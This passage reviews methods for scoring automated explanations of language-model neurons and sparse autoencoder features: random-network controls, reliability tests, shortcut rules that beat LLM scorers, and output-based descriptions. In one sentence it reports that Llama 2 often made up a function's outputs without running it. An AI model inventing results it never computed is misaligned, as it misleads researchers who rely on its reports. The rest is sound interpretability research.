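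An evaluator model checks a description by reading it and choosing which of three examples belongs to the function. The other two come from different functions, so random guessing is right a third of the time. Schwettmann and colleagues compared an agent that chose its own inputs with an explainer that saw only ten fixed examples, two of them related to the function. They also tested the agent with the fixed examples as a starting point. The table shows success rates with GPT-4.

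| Method | Concepts | Factual relations |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that chooses its own inputs | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Fixed examples only | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Agent that starts from the fixed examples | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The agent did badly on concepts when it had no examples, because it tended to start with simple words like "apple", "dog" and "car". Testing these words reveals nothing about a function that responds to *The New York Times* or to spiders. This supports the usual practice of starting with examples and experimenting afterwards. Llama 2, a weaker model, often made up a function's outputs without running it.

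The check is lenient because the wrong examples come from other functions and are usually easy to rule out. GPT-4's verbal descriptions of string functions succeeded 82% of the time, but only 23% of its programs for those functions gave the right output on all ten test strings. The best agent failed to describe 48% of all the functions adequately, often because it got the general behaviour right but missed an exception. Current models would probably do much better, particularly on numbers and strings. But real units are rarely as tidy as these functions, so success on *FIND* would not guarantee success on a real network.

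### Which scores fall when the explanation is wrong?

Known answers can also be used to test the scores themselves. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng use the example of a neuron that activates on pets, tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" has perfect recall, since it covers every image that activates the neuron, and "dog" has perfect precision, since every dog activates it. Only a measure sensitive to both false positives and missed activations will score "pet" above both.

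Two tests check whether 18 metrics give lower scores to concepts that are too narrow or too broad. Both tests start with a concept that describes a unit well and a list of the inputs that contain it. The missing-labels test removes half of the positive labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A metric passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90% of units in both tests.

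The first two columns of numbers in the table below are calculated for a unit that activates on one input in 1,000. Its explanation originally fits perfectly and scores 1 on every metric. The last two columns show how often the score fell for real units, averaged over eight sets of vision and language units.

| Metric | Score, half the labels removed | Score, labels doubled | Score fell, labels removed | Score fell, labels doubled |
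|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 94% | 100% |
| Overlap (intersection over union) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99% | 100% |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 46% | 100% |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 99% | 54% |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 24% | 70% |

F1, overlap, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. Correlation passed only on ordinary samples, not on top-and-random ones. Balanced accuracy and AUROC failed because, when a concept is rare, the false predictions are a tiny share of the inactive inputs. Detection with random negatives misses broad explanations for the same reason.

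Random label changes are artificial, but the results were almost the same when the added labels came from a real broader category. The researchers also tried the metrics on units with known functions, such as the output neurons of image classifiers, each of which stands for one class. They scored each metric on how consistently it ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Correlation averaged 0.88 on ordinary samples and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling. F1 averaged 0.81 and recall 0.67. Correlation on an ordinary sample therefore seems the best default, but rare concepts require a large sample, which top-and-random sampling was meant to avoid.

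### Patterns that depend on the corpus

Even a good metric can mislead if all the text comes from one source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers, which they call neurons. The questions from the website Quora that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the sentences that most strongly activated it described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking objects out of bags and pockets. A researcher with only one of these corpora would have found a clear pattern and mislabeled the neuron.

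The same was true of other neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four corpora, without telling them which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that strongly activated a neuron, but in only 14% of the random sets. However, the patterns changed with the corpus, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

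They suggest three causes:

- Each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's representation space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction differ from one corpus to the next.
- BERT places similar sentences close together. The top ten may therefore share a theme because they are neighbours, even if the neuron's activation does not track that theme elsewhere.
- People sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found a pattern in about half of the sets and another found more than one per set.

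Some meanings were consistent across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of about a quarter of all word-neuron pairs within a single corpus but only 1.9% in all four corpora, which is still far more than chance would produce.

Most of the scores described so far would not detect this illusion, because the test excerpts come from the same corpus as the exemplars. An explanation of neuron 221 as "questions about songs" could score well on new Quora questions. The obvious remedy is to test the explanation on a second corpus, which takes little extra work once the explanation exists.

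### A bad explanation or a bad feature?

When an explanation fails, researchers have to decide whether to rewrite it or give up on the unit. Puri and colleagues try to tell these cases apart by combining four measures. They use clarity, which relies on texts written from the explanation, and purity. They add responsiveness, which measures how well activations separate natural texts with the concept from those without it, and faithfulness, which concerns the feature's effect on the model's output.

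The explanation "belt" for the "under someone's belt" feature had low clarity but high responsiveness and purity, which suggests that the problem is the explanation's loose wording rather than the feature. Another feature had low purity even though its explanation captured its main concept, which suggests that the feature is polysemantic.

The same measures can also be used to compare neurons with features. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, neurons averaged 0.67 for clarity and 0.61 for purity, while sparse autoencoder features averaged 0.57 and 0.69. The features seem to respond to fewer unrelated things than the neurons do, but those things are harder to describe exactly. Features from a dictionary four times as large averaged 0.46 for clarity, perhaps because they represent finer distinctions.

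But purity also depends on the explanation. The features in the smaller dictionary averaged 0.43 for clarity and 0.60 for purity with Neuronpedia's explanations, and 0.57 and 0.69 with explanations from Puri and colleagues' own prompt. The features were the same, so some of the apparent impurity came from poor descriptions. It makes sense to try a few explanations before deciding that a feature is polysemantic.

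### Statistical tests of features

Some recent work treats a feature's label as a hypothesis and applies statistical tests to it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* starts with the 100 features whose activations differ most between step-by-step reasoning and other text. The measure is Cohen's d:

d = (mean activation on one set − mean activation on the other) / pooled standard deviation

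The researchers then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate a feature into text that contains no reasoning. They classified the feature as token-driven if this raised its activation by at least 0.8 standard deviations, with p below 0.01. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the candidate features activated after such insertions. A language model wrote counterexamples for the remaining features, and no feature passed every test.

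The criteria are strict, and the researchers classify each feature by the largest effect among several ways of inserting tokens, which makes it easier to call a feature token-driven. The results are good evidence against the label "reasoning". They don't rule out that a model uses some of these features when it reasons, although altering the features' activations in a small experiment barely changed benchmark results.

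Testing thousands of features also produces false discoveries. If none of 10,000 features had any connection to a task, about 100 would still pass a test at p < 0.01. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that preserve their correlations with one another but have no connection of their own to the task. Comparing each feature with its copy gives an estimate of how many selected features are false discoveries. The paper also argues that explanation scores cannot identify false discoveries, because they measure how good an explanation is, not whether the feature is genuine.

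Choosing among explanations carries a similar risk. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the search for an explanation as machine learning in reverse and uses this to derive guarantees like those for classifiers. With 25 candidate explanations and 200 random test excerpts, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound from learning theory, guarantees with 95% confidence only that every measured accuracy is within 0.13 of the true one. A difference of a few hundredths between two explanations of the same unit is therefore often meaningless.

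### What vague explanations are good for

Huang and colleagues accept that explanations like GPT-4's can help people explore hypotheses about a model. Someone looking for neurons that respond to colours can search 300,000 descriptions in seconds and then check the results by hand. An F1 of 0.56 is useful here because the alternative is to look through neurons at random. False matches waste only a little time, though the search will also miss neurons whose descriptions leave out the relevant pattern. The case for using the descriptions is much weaker if nobody checks the results, or if someone uses the descriptions to choose which neurons to edit.

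People also tend to rate these explanations highly. In the study by Lee and colleagues, five of the researchers rated explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. GPT-4's explanations averaged between 4.3 and 4.4, but simulation scores for neurons selected in the same way averaged only about 0.22. The simulator was a weaker model, which may account for part of the gap. The raters probably also had an easier question to answer, since an explanation can fit the activations they see and still predict activations on new text poorly.

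Many human studies show raters only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. This measures recall alone, so "animal" would get a perfect score for the pet neuron. Those inputs also account for very little of what a unit does. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* switched off neurons in an image classifier one at a time and measured how much the predictions changed on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for 0.26% of its total effect, and the top 10% of images accounted for 31%.

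Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, instead use human ratings to estimate how well an explanation fits across all inputs. Sampling images uniformly would be expensive because most neither activate the neuron nor contain the concept, so they show raters the most informative images more often and give those ratings less weight to compensate. In their study of two vision models, this cut the cost by a factor of about 30.

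## Controls that expose uninformative scores

Researchers can use units with known functions to test whether a score falls when an explanation is wrong. For most real features, nobody knows the right explanation, so a good score is harder to interpret. Researchers can then run the same pipeline where a good score should be hard to get, for example on an untrained network. Several groups have tried this since 2025, and the scores often fell less than one would hope.

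### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. Such models have learned no concepts. If explanation scores reflect what a model has learned, they should be much lower for these models than for trained ones.

The subject models came from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers also published the weights from before training. For sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Heap and colleagues compared five versions:

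- the trained model
- the same model before any training
- the trained model with all of its weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance
- the same randomised model, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the input
- a noise control, which is the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token every time the token occurs

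Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 sampled features from each autoencoder and scored the explanations by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, and only the noise control scored close to chance. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. In the smallest models, the random networks scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference between trained and random networks in a one-layer model.

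The noise control shows that the pipeline does not give high scores to everything. Unlike noise, a random network preserves the link between a word and its vector. The word "papers" enters the network as the same vector every time and comes out as a similar one. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature for "papers", which a language model can easily describe. Heap and colleagues show such a feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model. It responds to "papers" whether the text is about essays, sandpaper or the documents a driver carries. In a randomised version, another feature responds to "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark.

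To measure how far features depend on single words, they calculated the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens. If p_v is the share of a feature's total activation in its top exemplars that falls on token v, the entropy is

H = −Σ_v p_v log p_v

With logarithms to base 2, a feature that is active only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from early to later layers in trained models, but in the random networks it was generally lower and did not rise.

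Entropy is more informative when combined with the fuzzing score, because high entropy alone does not make a feature abstract. The noise control had the highest entropy because its features followed no pattern and were spread over many tokens. In the random networks, features with higher entropy tended to have worse scores. The trained model also had features with both high entropy and high scores. These features respond to many different words, but a short description still predicts when they do. One would expect such features from a model that has learned something, but an average score over all features hides them.

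It would be a mistake to conclude that the scores for random networks are wrong. If a feature responds to the word "papers", the explanation "the word 'papers'" is correct and deserves a high score. Heap and colleagues accept that simple features of this kind may really exist in random networks, and they sketch how. Suppose each input vector x is a sum of a few directions from a large set, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying x by any weight matrix W gives

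Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying the input by W changes the directions but keeps the sparse coefficients z, so an autoencoder can look for the same features in the output, even if W is random. In small simulations, random networks with a non-linear layer seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks mostly preserve sparse structure or create it.

The experiment therefore shows that a high average score does not establish that a dictionary contains what the model learned. It does not show that autoencoders miss what trained models learn. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders found considerably more structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that language may differ because its concepts are rare and line up with particular words, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

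### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the subject model alone and randomised the autoencoder instead. They trained three restricted versions on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 features:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions keep their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but the cosine similarity between each one and its random start must stay at 0.8 or above.
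- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine when a feature is active stay random. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the directions.

The test used a version of detection to score 200 features from each autoencoder. GPT-4o mini wrote an explanation of each feature from up to 15 of its top exemplars, then used the explanation to classify 50 excerpts that activate the feature and 50 random ones. The fully trained autoencoder had an average accuracy of 0.90. The soft-frozen one had 0.87 according to the paper's summary and 0.88 in its main text. Features of the restricted autoencoders also had sensible descriptions, such as expressions about future events and deadlines, or words for kindness and other good qualities.

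How damaging this is depends on how random the soft-frozen decoder really is. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given direction lying within the allowed distance of even one of the 73,728 random starts is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The dictionary therefore almost certainly cannot contain the model's true directions. But it can lean towards them. A direction at the limit has the form

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

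where r is the random start and u is any direction at right angles to r, which training is free to choose. Such a feature can have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a direction that is useful for reconstruction. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of around 0.02. A soft-frozen decoder can learn a great deal within its limits.

Both decoder restrictions also leave the encoder unrestricted. The encoder determines which texts activate a feature, and an explanation of the feature's inputs describes those texts. The near tie between 0.90 and 0.87 is good evidence that the score provides little information about a feature's direction, so a high score gives little assurance to anyone who wants to use that direction to change the model's behaviour. The near tie is weaker evidence that the explanations describe nothing learned.

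Scores did drop on the frozen encoder, which is the harder test, and only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. That is still a lot for activation patterns that come from random weights. Bolukbasi and colleagues' work on BERT suggests this may be because a trained model places similar texts close together, so the texts furthest along almost any direction can share a theme.

Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they say that the restricted autoencoders match the fully trained one. On a test of whether a single feature can identify a concept such as sentiment, the best restricted version scored 0.69 and the full one 0.72. On a test of whether swapping features changes one fact and leaves others alone, they scored 0.73 and 0.72. With three training runs each, the full autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on the first test and 20 of 30 on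 the second. The explanation scores come from a single run. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on autoencoders themselves.

Cunningham and colleagues found that explanations of autoencoder features had higher simulation scores than explanations of neurons, random directions or the directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most. These results are compatible with those of Korznikov and colleagues. PCA directions take non-zero values on nearly every token, while an autoencoder, frozen or not, keeps only a few features active at a time. A unit that is rarely active may be easier to describe. If so, the comparison with PCA shows the benefit of sparsity, and isolating the benefit of training requires a comparison with an equally sparse random dictionary.

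### The same features under different settings

Randomising a model or a dictionary changes what the explainer describes. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) kept the features the same and changed the pipeline instead. If a score measures a property of the feature, it should not depend much on which excerpts the pipeline sampled.

They aimed for about 250 features from each of two subject models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B, and used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They changed one of four things at a time:

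- the corpus (a mixed collection called the Pile, web pages from C4, Wikipedia or program code)
- the sample, with five random draws of ten excerpts from the 100 that most strongly activate the feature
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. To summarise the results, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares two kinds of variation:

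ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance between features and σ²_within is the variance of one feature's score when the setting changes. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 between features and 0.2 from run to run for the same feature, the ICC is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2, so four fifths of the variance comes from the pipeline. By convention, values below 0.5 count as poor reliability and values of 0.75 or more as good. An estimate can fall slightly below zero when scores for the same feature agree no better than scores for different ones.

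The table gives the ICC for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Sample | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

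Rewording an explanation made little difference except in fuzzing. A test of meaning should be insensitive to wording, though Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and scored them. Changing the corpus or the sample made a large difference for every scoring method. The effect of the corpus is partly legitimate, because a feature may respond to something that occurs in web pages but not in code. But scores also disagreed widely between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on each overlapped less than two random sets of ten would.

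Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the variance comes from each setting and how much from the choice among three kinds of autoencoder. For simulation on Pythia-160M, they attribute 59% of the variance to the sample alone and less than 7% to the autoencoder's architecture in the text, but their full table gives 50% and 2%. On either set of figures, the choice of excerpts mattered far more than the choice of autoencoder. Architecture had its largest share in detection on Apertus-8B, at 11% in the text and 15% in the table, but the corpus still accounted for about half of the variance.

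If two papers use different corpora or samples, a difference between their scores is therefore poor evidence that one kind of autoencoder is better. The three architectures may produce features that are equally easy to describe, so the scores didn't necessarily miss a real difference between them. A comparison within one paper is safer, because both dictionaries go through the same pipeline and averaging over hundreds of features removes much of the noise.

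Some of the instability may be specific to this set-up. The average simulation scores for the five samples on Pythia-160M were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. With around 240 features, independent random draws should move the average by only about 0.02, so the samples must have differed in something that affected all the features at once. The scorer's prompt also asked for one number per text, whereas the original method predicts one per token, so each correlation may have been computed from only a few numbers. For one feature, the five samples led to almost identical explanations, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Chen scored 49 features token by token and found much better agreement, with estimated reliabilities of about 0.9 when the test excerpts were split in half and the explanation was held fixed.

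Fuzzing scores on Pythia-160M averaged only 0.53 to 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores that close to chance contain little information about features, so a low ICC is almost inevitable. Paulo and colleagues reported median fuzzing scores of about 0.76 for Gemma 2 9B, and a version of the test that works that well may also be more stable.

### Rules that never read the explanation

A score can be stable without measuring how good the explanation is. If the test items in every run contain a clue to the right answer, the clue adds no variance, and changing the corpus or sample will not reveal it. Chen looked for such clues by writing simple rules that use information about how an item was built, but not its text or the explanation.

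The fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia are the clearest case. A typical run has 20 positive excerpts, which activate the feature, and five negative ones, which don't. In a positive excerpt, the program marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the excerpt's maximum. A negative excerpt has no activations, so the program marks tokens at random. The number it marks is the average number of active tokens in the positive excerpts, rounded up.

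These two procedures count different things. Suppose three tokens in each positive excerpt have activations of 10, 2 and 1. Only the first reaches 0.3 of the maximum, so the excerpt gets one mark. But three tokens are active, so n is 3 and every negative gets three marks. Anyone who knows this can classify every item correctly by counting the marks.

In 1,001 stored runs on 500 features of GPT-2 small, the negatives had 3.6 marks on average and the positives had 1.9. Chen's rule classifies an excerpt as negative if it has exactly n marks and as positive otherwise. Since all negatives have n marks, the rule's only errors are the roughly 6% of positives that also have n marks. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the original scoring, mostly Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B.

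The rule has an advantage over a real scorer because Chen gives it n, although a scorer that sees several excerpts together might be able to guess n. Chen also tried a second rule, which answers yes when an excerpt has fewer marks than the most heavily marked excerpt in the run, and it scored 0.905. Chen had found this rule by looking at the data, which tends to inflate scores, so Chen then fixed the rule, registered the test in advance and applied the rule to 500 new features. It scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs for Gemma 2 2B, the second rule's lead was too uncertain to support a conclusion, but the rule that is given n again did far better than the language models, scoring 0.981 against 0.794.

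There is a simple limit on what such rules can achieve. If P₊(k) and P₋(k) are the shares of positives and negatives with k marks, the best rule based on the count alone has a balanced accuracy of

½ (1 + ½ Σ_k |P₊(k) − P₋(k)|)

The score is 1 when the two distributions do not overlap and 0.5 when they are identical. Giving the negatives the same distribution of marks as the positives therefore fixes the problem.

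Other pipelines contain different clues that allow high scores without an explanation. One version of Paulo and colleagues' Delphi library always marks the token at one fixed position in a negative excerpt, and a rule that checks this position scores 0.978. Neuronpedia's excerpts for GPT-2 small are 17 tokens long with the strongest activation in the middle. In simulation, predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.732 without any explanation. SAEBench shows its excerpts without marks, so a rule based on marks cannot work there.

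#### Whether the scorers used the clues

A language model may not use a clue that is present in the data. Chen gave each negative the marks of a positive excerpt of the same length and had Llama 3.1 70B score the items again. The counting rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499, as it should, but Llama's changed by only 0.001. In the stored results, neither language model was less likely to accept positives that had n marks. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted positives 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked. It may have relied partly on position, or such excerpts may be harder to judge.

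Chen also did not show that published rankings are wrong. Paulo and colleagues had found fuzzing scores 0.03 higher for a dictionary of 131,000 features than for one of 16,000. Llama's scores did not reproduce that gap, and matching the marks changed the difference between the dictionaries by only 0.004. In another test, the commercial model Jev ranked 49 features on Neuronpedia's excerpts and again on excerpts without the clue, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. But when Chen added a position clue to half of the features, the planned test for harm to the ranking never detected any. The added clue had barely changed the ranking, so it is still unclear whether the test would detect a clue that changed it more.

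The safest conclusion is that a fuzzing score of 0.84 is not by itself strong support for an explanation, because a program that ignores the explanation can score higher on these items.

### Shuffled explanations

A more direct control is to give the scorer the explanation of a different feature. If the score stays high, it does not depend on having the right explanation. Paulo and colleagues included a version of this control when they compared explainers, and random explanations scored 0.51.

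Chen used the control on test excerpts designed to have no position clue. The excerpts for each of 49 features were 64-token windows of web text, usually five that activate the feature and five random ones, with the strongest activation at a random position. Always predicting the middle token gave a correlation of 0.003. Jev's simulations scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and the real explanation did better for 46 of the 49 features. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. On the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons that Bills and colleagues had explained, Jev scored 0.197 with GPT-4's explanations and 0.017 with shuffled ones. These explanations clearly contain information about the neurons, even though most of the scores are low.

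A low score with shuffled explanations does not show that a scorer needs explanations, however, because a wrong explanation can mislead a scorer that would have done well with none. Chen trained a small model to predict activations on Neuronpedia's 17-token excerpts. It scored 0.526 on new features and kept only 31% of that score when the explanations were shuffled. The same kind of model, trained without explanations, achieved 83% of the first model's score (0.438) from the excerpts alone.

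Chen therefore counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if the scorer beats the best rule that ignores explanations when given the real explanation, and doesn't beat it when given a shuffled one. Jev met both conditions on the random windows, but on Neuronpedia's short excerpts its score of 0.478 was well below the position rule's.

The drop from 0.478 to 0.331 also shows how easily comparing scores from different tests can mislead. When Chen varied centring and length separately, using 17 tokens instead of 64 raised the score by 0.084, while centring the activation made almost no difference. The position clue therefore seems to explain little of the drop.

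### What to report

Heap and colleagues recommend also running every evaluation on a randomised subject model and measuring how abstract the features are. Korznikov and colleagues suggest training their three restricted autoencoders beside any new kind of autoencoder, with the same data and settings. They also suggest repeating the training with several random seeds where possible, and looking at the gap on each measure separately instead of declaring an overall pass or fail.

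Van der Ben and colleagues offer a checklist of what a paper should state:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- the number of activating excerpts and how the researchers chose them
- the number of independent samples, with an acknowledgement if there was only one
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

For the last item, they propose repeating the evaluation with several random samples. The ICC should be at least 0.5, and the top-ranked features should overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. The threshold is demanding, since none of their four scores reached an ICC of 0.5 when the sample changed. They say that passing is a minimum condition for comparing dictionaries and does not show that the score measures the right thing.

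Chen recommends four checks on the test items. Researchers should accompany every score with the score of the best rule that ignores explanations, and draw the marks on negatives from the same distribution as those on positives. They should also cut excerpts at random positions, and include the special token that marks the beginning of a text when they compute activations. When Chen recomputed activations for GPT-2 small, their median correlation with the stored ones was 0.08 without this token and 0.98 with it.

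The remaining check splits a simulation score into two parts:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

In this formula, r_w is the correlation between true and simulated activations after subtracting each excerpt's average, and r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' averages. The terms η² and η̂² are the shares of the variance in the true and simulated activations that lie between excerpts. The first part of the score comes from finding the right tokens within an excerpt, and the second from telling active excerpts from inactive ones. On the random windows, 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from the first part. On the GPT-2 XL neurons, Jev beat GPT-4 by 0.037, but 0.027 of that came from the second part, so Jev was hardly better at finding the right tokens.

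Some of these checks take much more computation than others. Counting marks needs no language model, and shuffling explanations only requires scoring everything twice. Van der Ben and colleagues needed about 6,000 language model calls, or six hours, for five samples for Pythia-160M. Each restricted autoencoder took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on one graphics processor. It seems reasonable to expect the checks that take little computation from anyone who publishes explanation scores, and the restricted autoencoders from those who claim that a new kind of autoencoder finds better features.

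## Explaining a feature by its effect on the output

Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one such feature, for reputation, in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. It is active where a word associated with reputation is likely to come next, such as after "the scandal damaged the company's" or "a surgeon best known for". Its detection score was only 0.6.

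To describe the inputs well, an explainer would have to work out when a reputation word is likely, which the model's earlier layers compute. Paulo and colleagues expect this to get harder as subject models become more capable, while the effect on the output may stay easy to describe. The effect also matters most for steering, which means changing the model's behaviour by raising or lowering a feature's activation. Huang and colleagues had already found that GPT-4's explanations helped little in choosing which neurons to intervene on.

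### Descriptions from output tokens

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues propose two ways to describe a feature's effect. The first is vocabulary projection. A language model ends by multiplying its final vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding W_U. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. Vocabulary projection applies the same step to the feature's own direction d:

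w = W_U · LayerNorm(d)

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model normally applies just before the unembedding. The result, w, has one number per token. GPT-4o mini writes a description from the 50 tokens with the highest numbers and the 50 with the lowest. Computing w needs only one matrix multiplication and no text, but it ignores everything that later layers do with the feature.

The second method, TokenChange, includes those layers. The researchers run 32 random prompts of 32 tokens through the model, then run them again with the feature's activation fixed at a high value. They average the change in each token's logit across the prompts and give the explainer the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most.

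The excerpts that activate one feature most strongly include "a full out bidding war" and a sentence about Amazon winning a game, and the explainer described their theme as bidding in a competitive context. The projection gives "war" in several languages. Together, the excerpts and the projection suggest that the feature promotes the word "war" in business and social contexts, as in "trade war" or "culture war", which neither shows alone.

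The researchers combined the methods in two ways. In a raw ensemble, the explainer receives the top exemplars and both token lists and writes one description. A concatenated ensemble joins the three finished descriptions.

### Testing descriptions on inputs and outputs

The evaluation covered about 10,700 units: autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each description was tested in two ways, both using Gemini 1.5 Pro.

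For the input test, Gemini wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the subject model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think that", while the researchers amplified or suppressed the unit at four strengths. They did the same with two random units. Gemini then read the description and picked which of the three sets of 12 texts matched it, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

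The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, followed by the percentage that passed the output test. "Residual" features come from the running vector that each layer updates, and "MLP" features come from the feed-forward blocks.

| Description based on | Gemma 2 2B, residual | Gemma 2 2B, MLP | Llama 3.1 8B, residual | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
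| Top exemplars | 57, 49 | 50, 35 | 30, 72 | 86, 37 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50, 57 | 21, 37 | 18, 64 | 71, 46 |
| TokenChange | 45, 55 | 22, 40 | 21, 72 | 74, 44 |
| All three, raw | 67, 65 | 56, 49 | 36, 71 | 86, 42 |
| All three, concatenated | 58, 67 | 32, 50 | 29, 75 | 85, 45 |

Exemplars did better than either output method on the input test in every column. They usually did worse on the output test, although for Llama's residual features they matched TokenChange and beat vocabulary projection. The raw ensemble roughly matched or beat exemplars alone on both tests in every column, so adding the token lists seems worthwhile whenever exemplars are available.

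For the Llama neurons, the researchers also tested the descriptions that Choi and colleagues had selected from many candidates by simulation score. These passed the input test 90% of the time, the best result for those neurons, but the output test only 39% of the time. Selecting more strictly for descriptions that fit a neuron's inputs did little to improve how well they described its outputs.

The input percentages can't be compared across columns. If a description is wrong, a sparse feature will often stay at zero on all ten sentences, which counts as a failure. But a neuron's activation nearly always varies, so even a useless description would pass about half the time.

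Output descriptions can also help to find inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as never active, and wrote 1,600 prompts for each from its output tokens and descriptions. This activated 62% of the residual features but only 9% of the MLP ones. In most successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. Some of the success may come from trying so many prompts, but the result shows that a feature can appear "dead" just because the corpus lacked text that activates it.

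Both methods depend on the vocabulary, so they are poorly suited to features that no set of output words expresses, such as one that tracks a token's position in the text.

### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues proposed a graded score for output explanations. The ablation score uses the model's output to test a description of a neuron's inputs, but intervention scoring tests a description of the effect itself:

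S = E_x [ log p(z | t′) − log p(z | t) ]

Here z is the explanation, t is the subject model's normal continuation of prompt x, t′ is its continuation with the feature amplified, and E_x is the average over prompts. The scorer, a base version of Llama 3.1 8B, is given each continuation and then the start of a sentence stating that the passage contains an amplified amount of something, and p is the probability it assigns to the explanation coming next. If the explanation "reputation" has a probability of 2% after the amplified text and 0.5% after the normal text, that prompt contributes ln 4, or about 1.4.

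The explainer receives ten prompts, each with the tokens whose probabilities the intervention raised most. Scoring uses 30 other prompts, with continuations of up to eight tokens.

The strength of the intervention matters because a strong enough one makes almost any feature look easy to explain. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) amplified a feature whose projection gives forms of the word "hair". Gemma 2 wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess when the strength was moderate, and repeated "hair" over and over when it was high. Any scorer could identify the second text, but it is little evidence of what the feature does in normal operation. Researchers also cannot add the same amount to every feature's activation, since that amount may overwhelm the model through one feature and change nothing through another.

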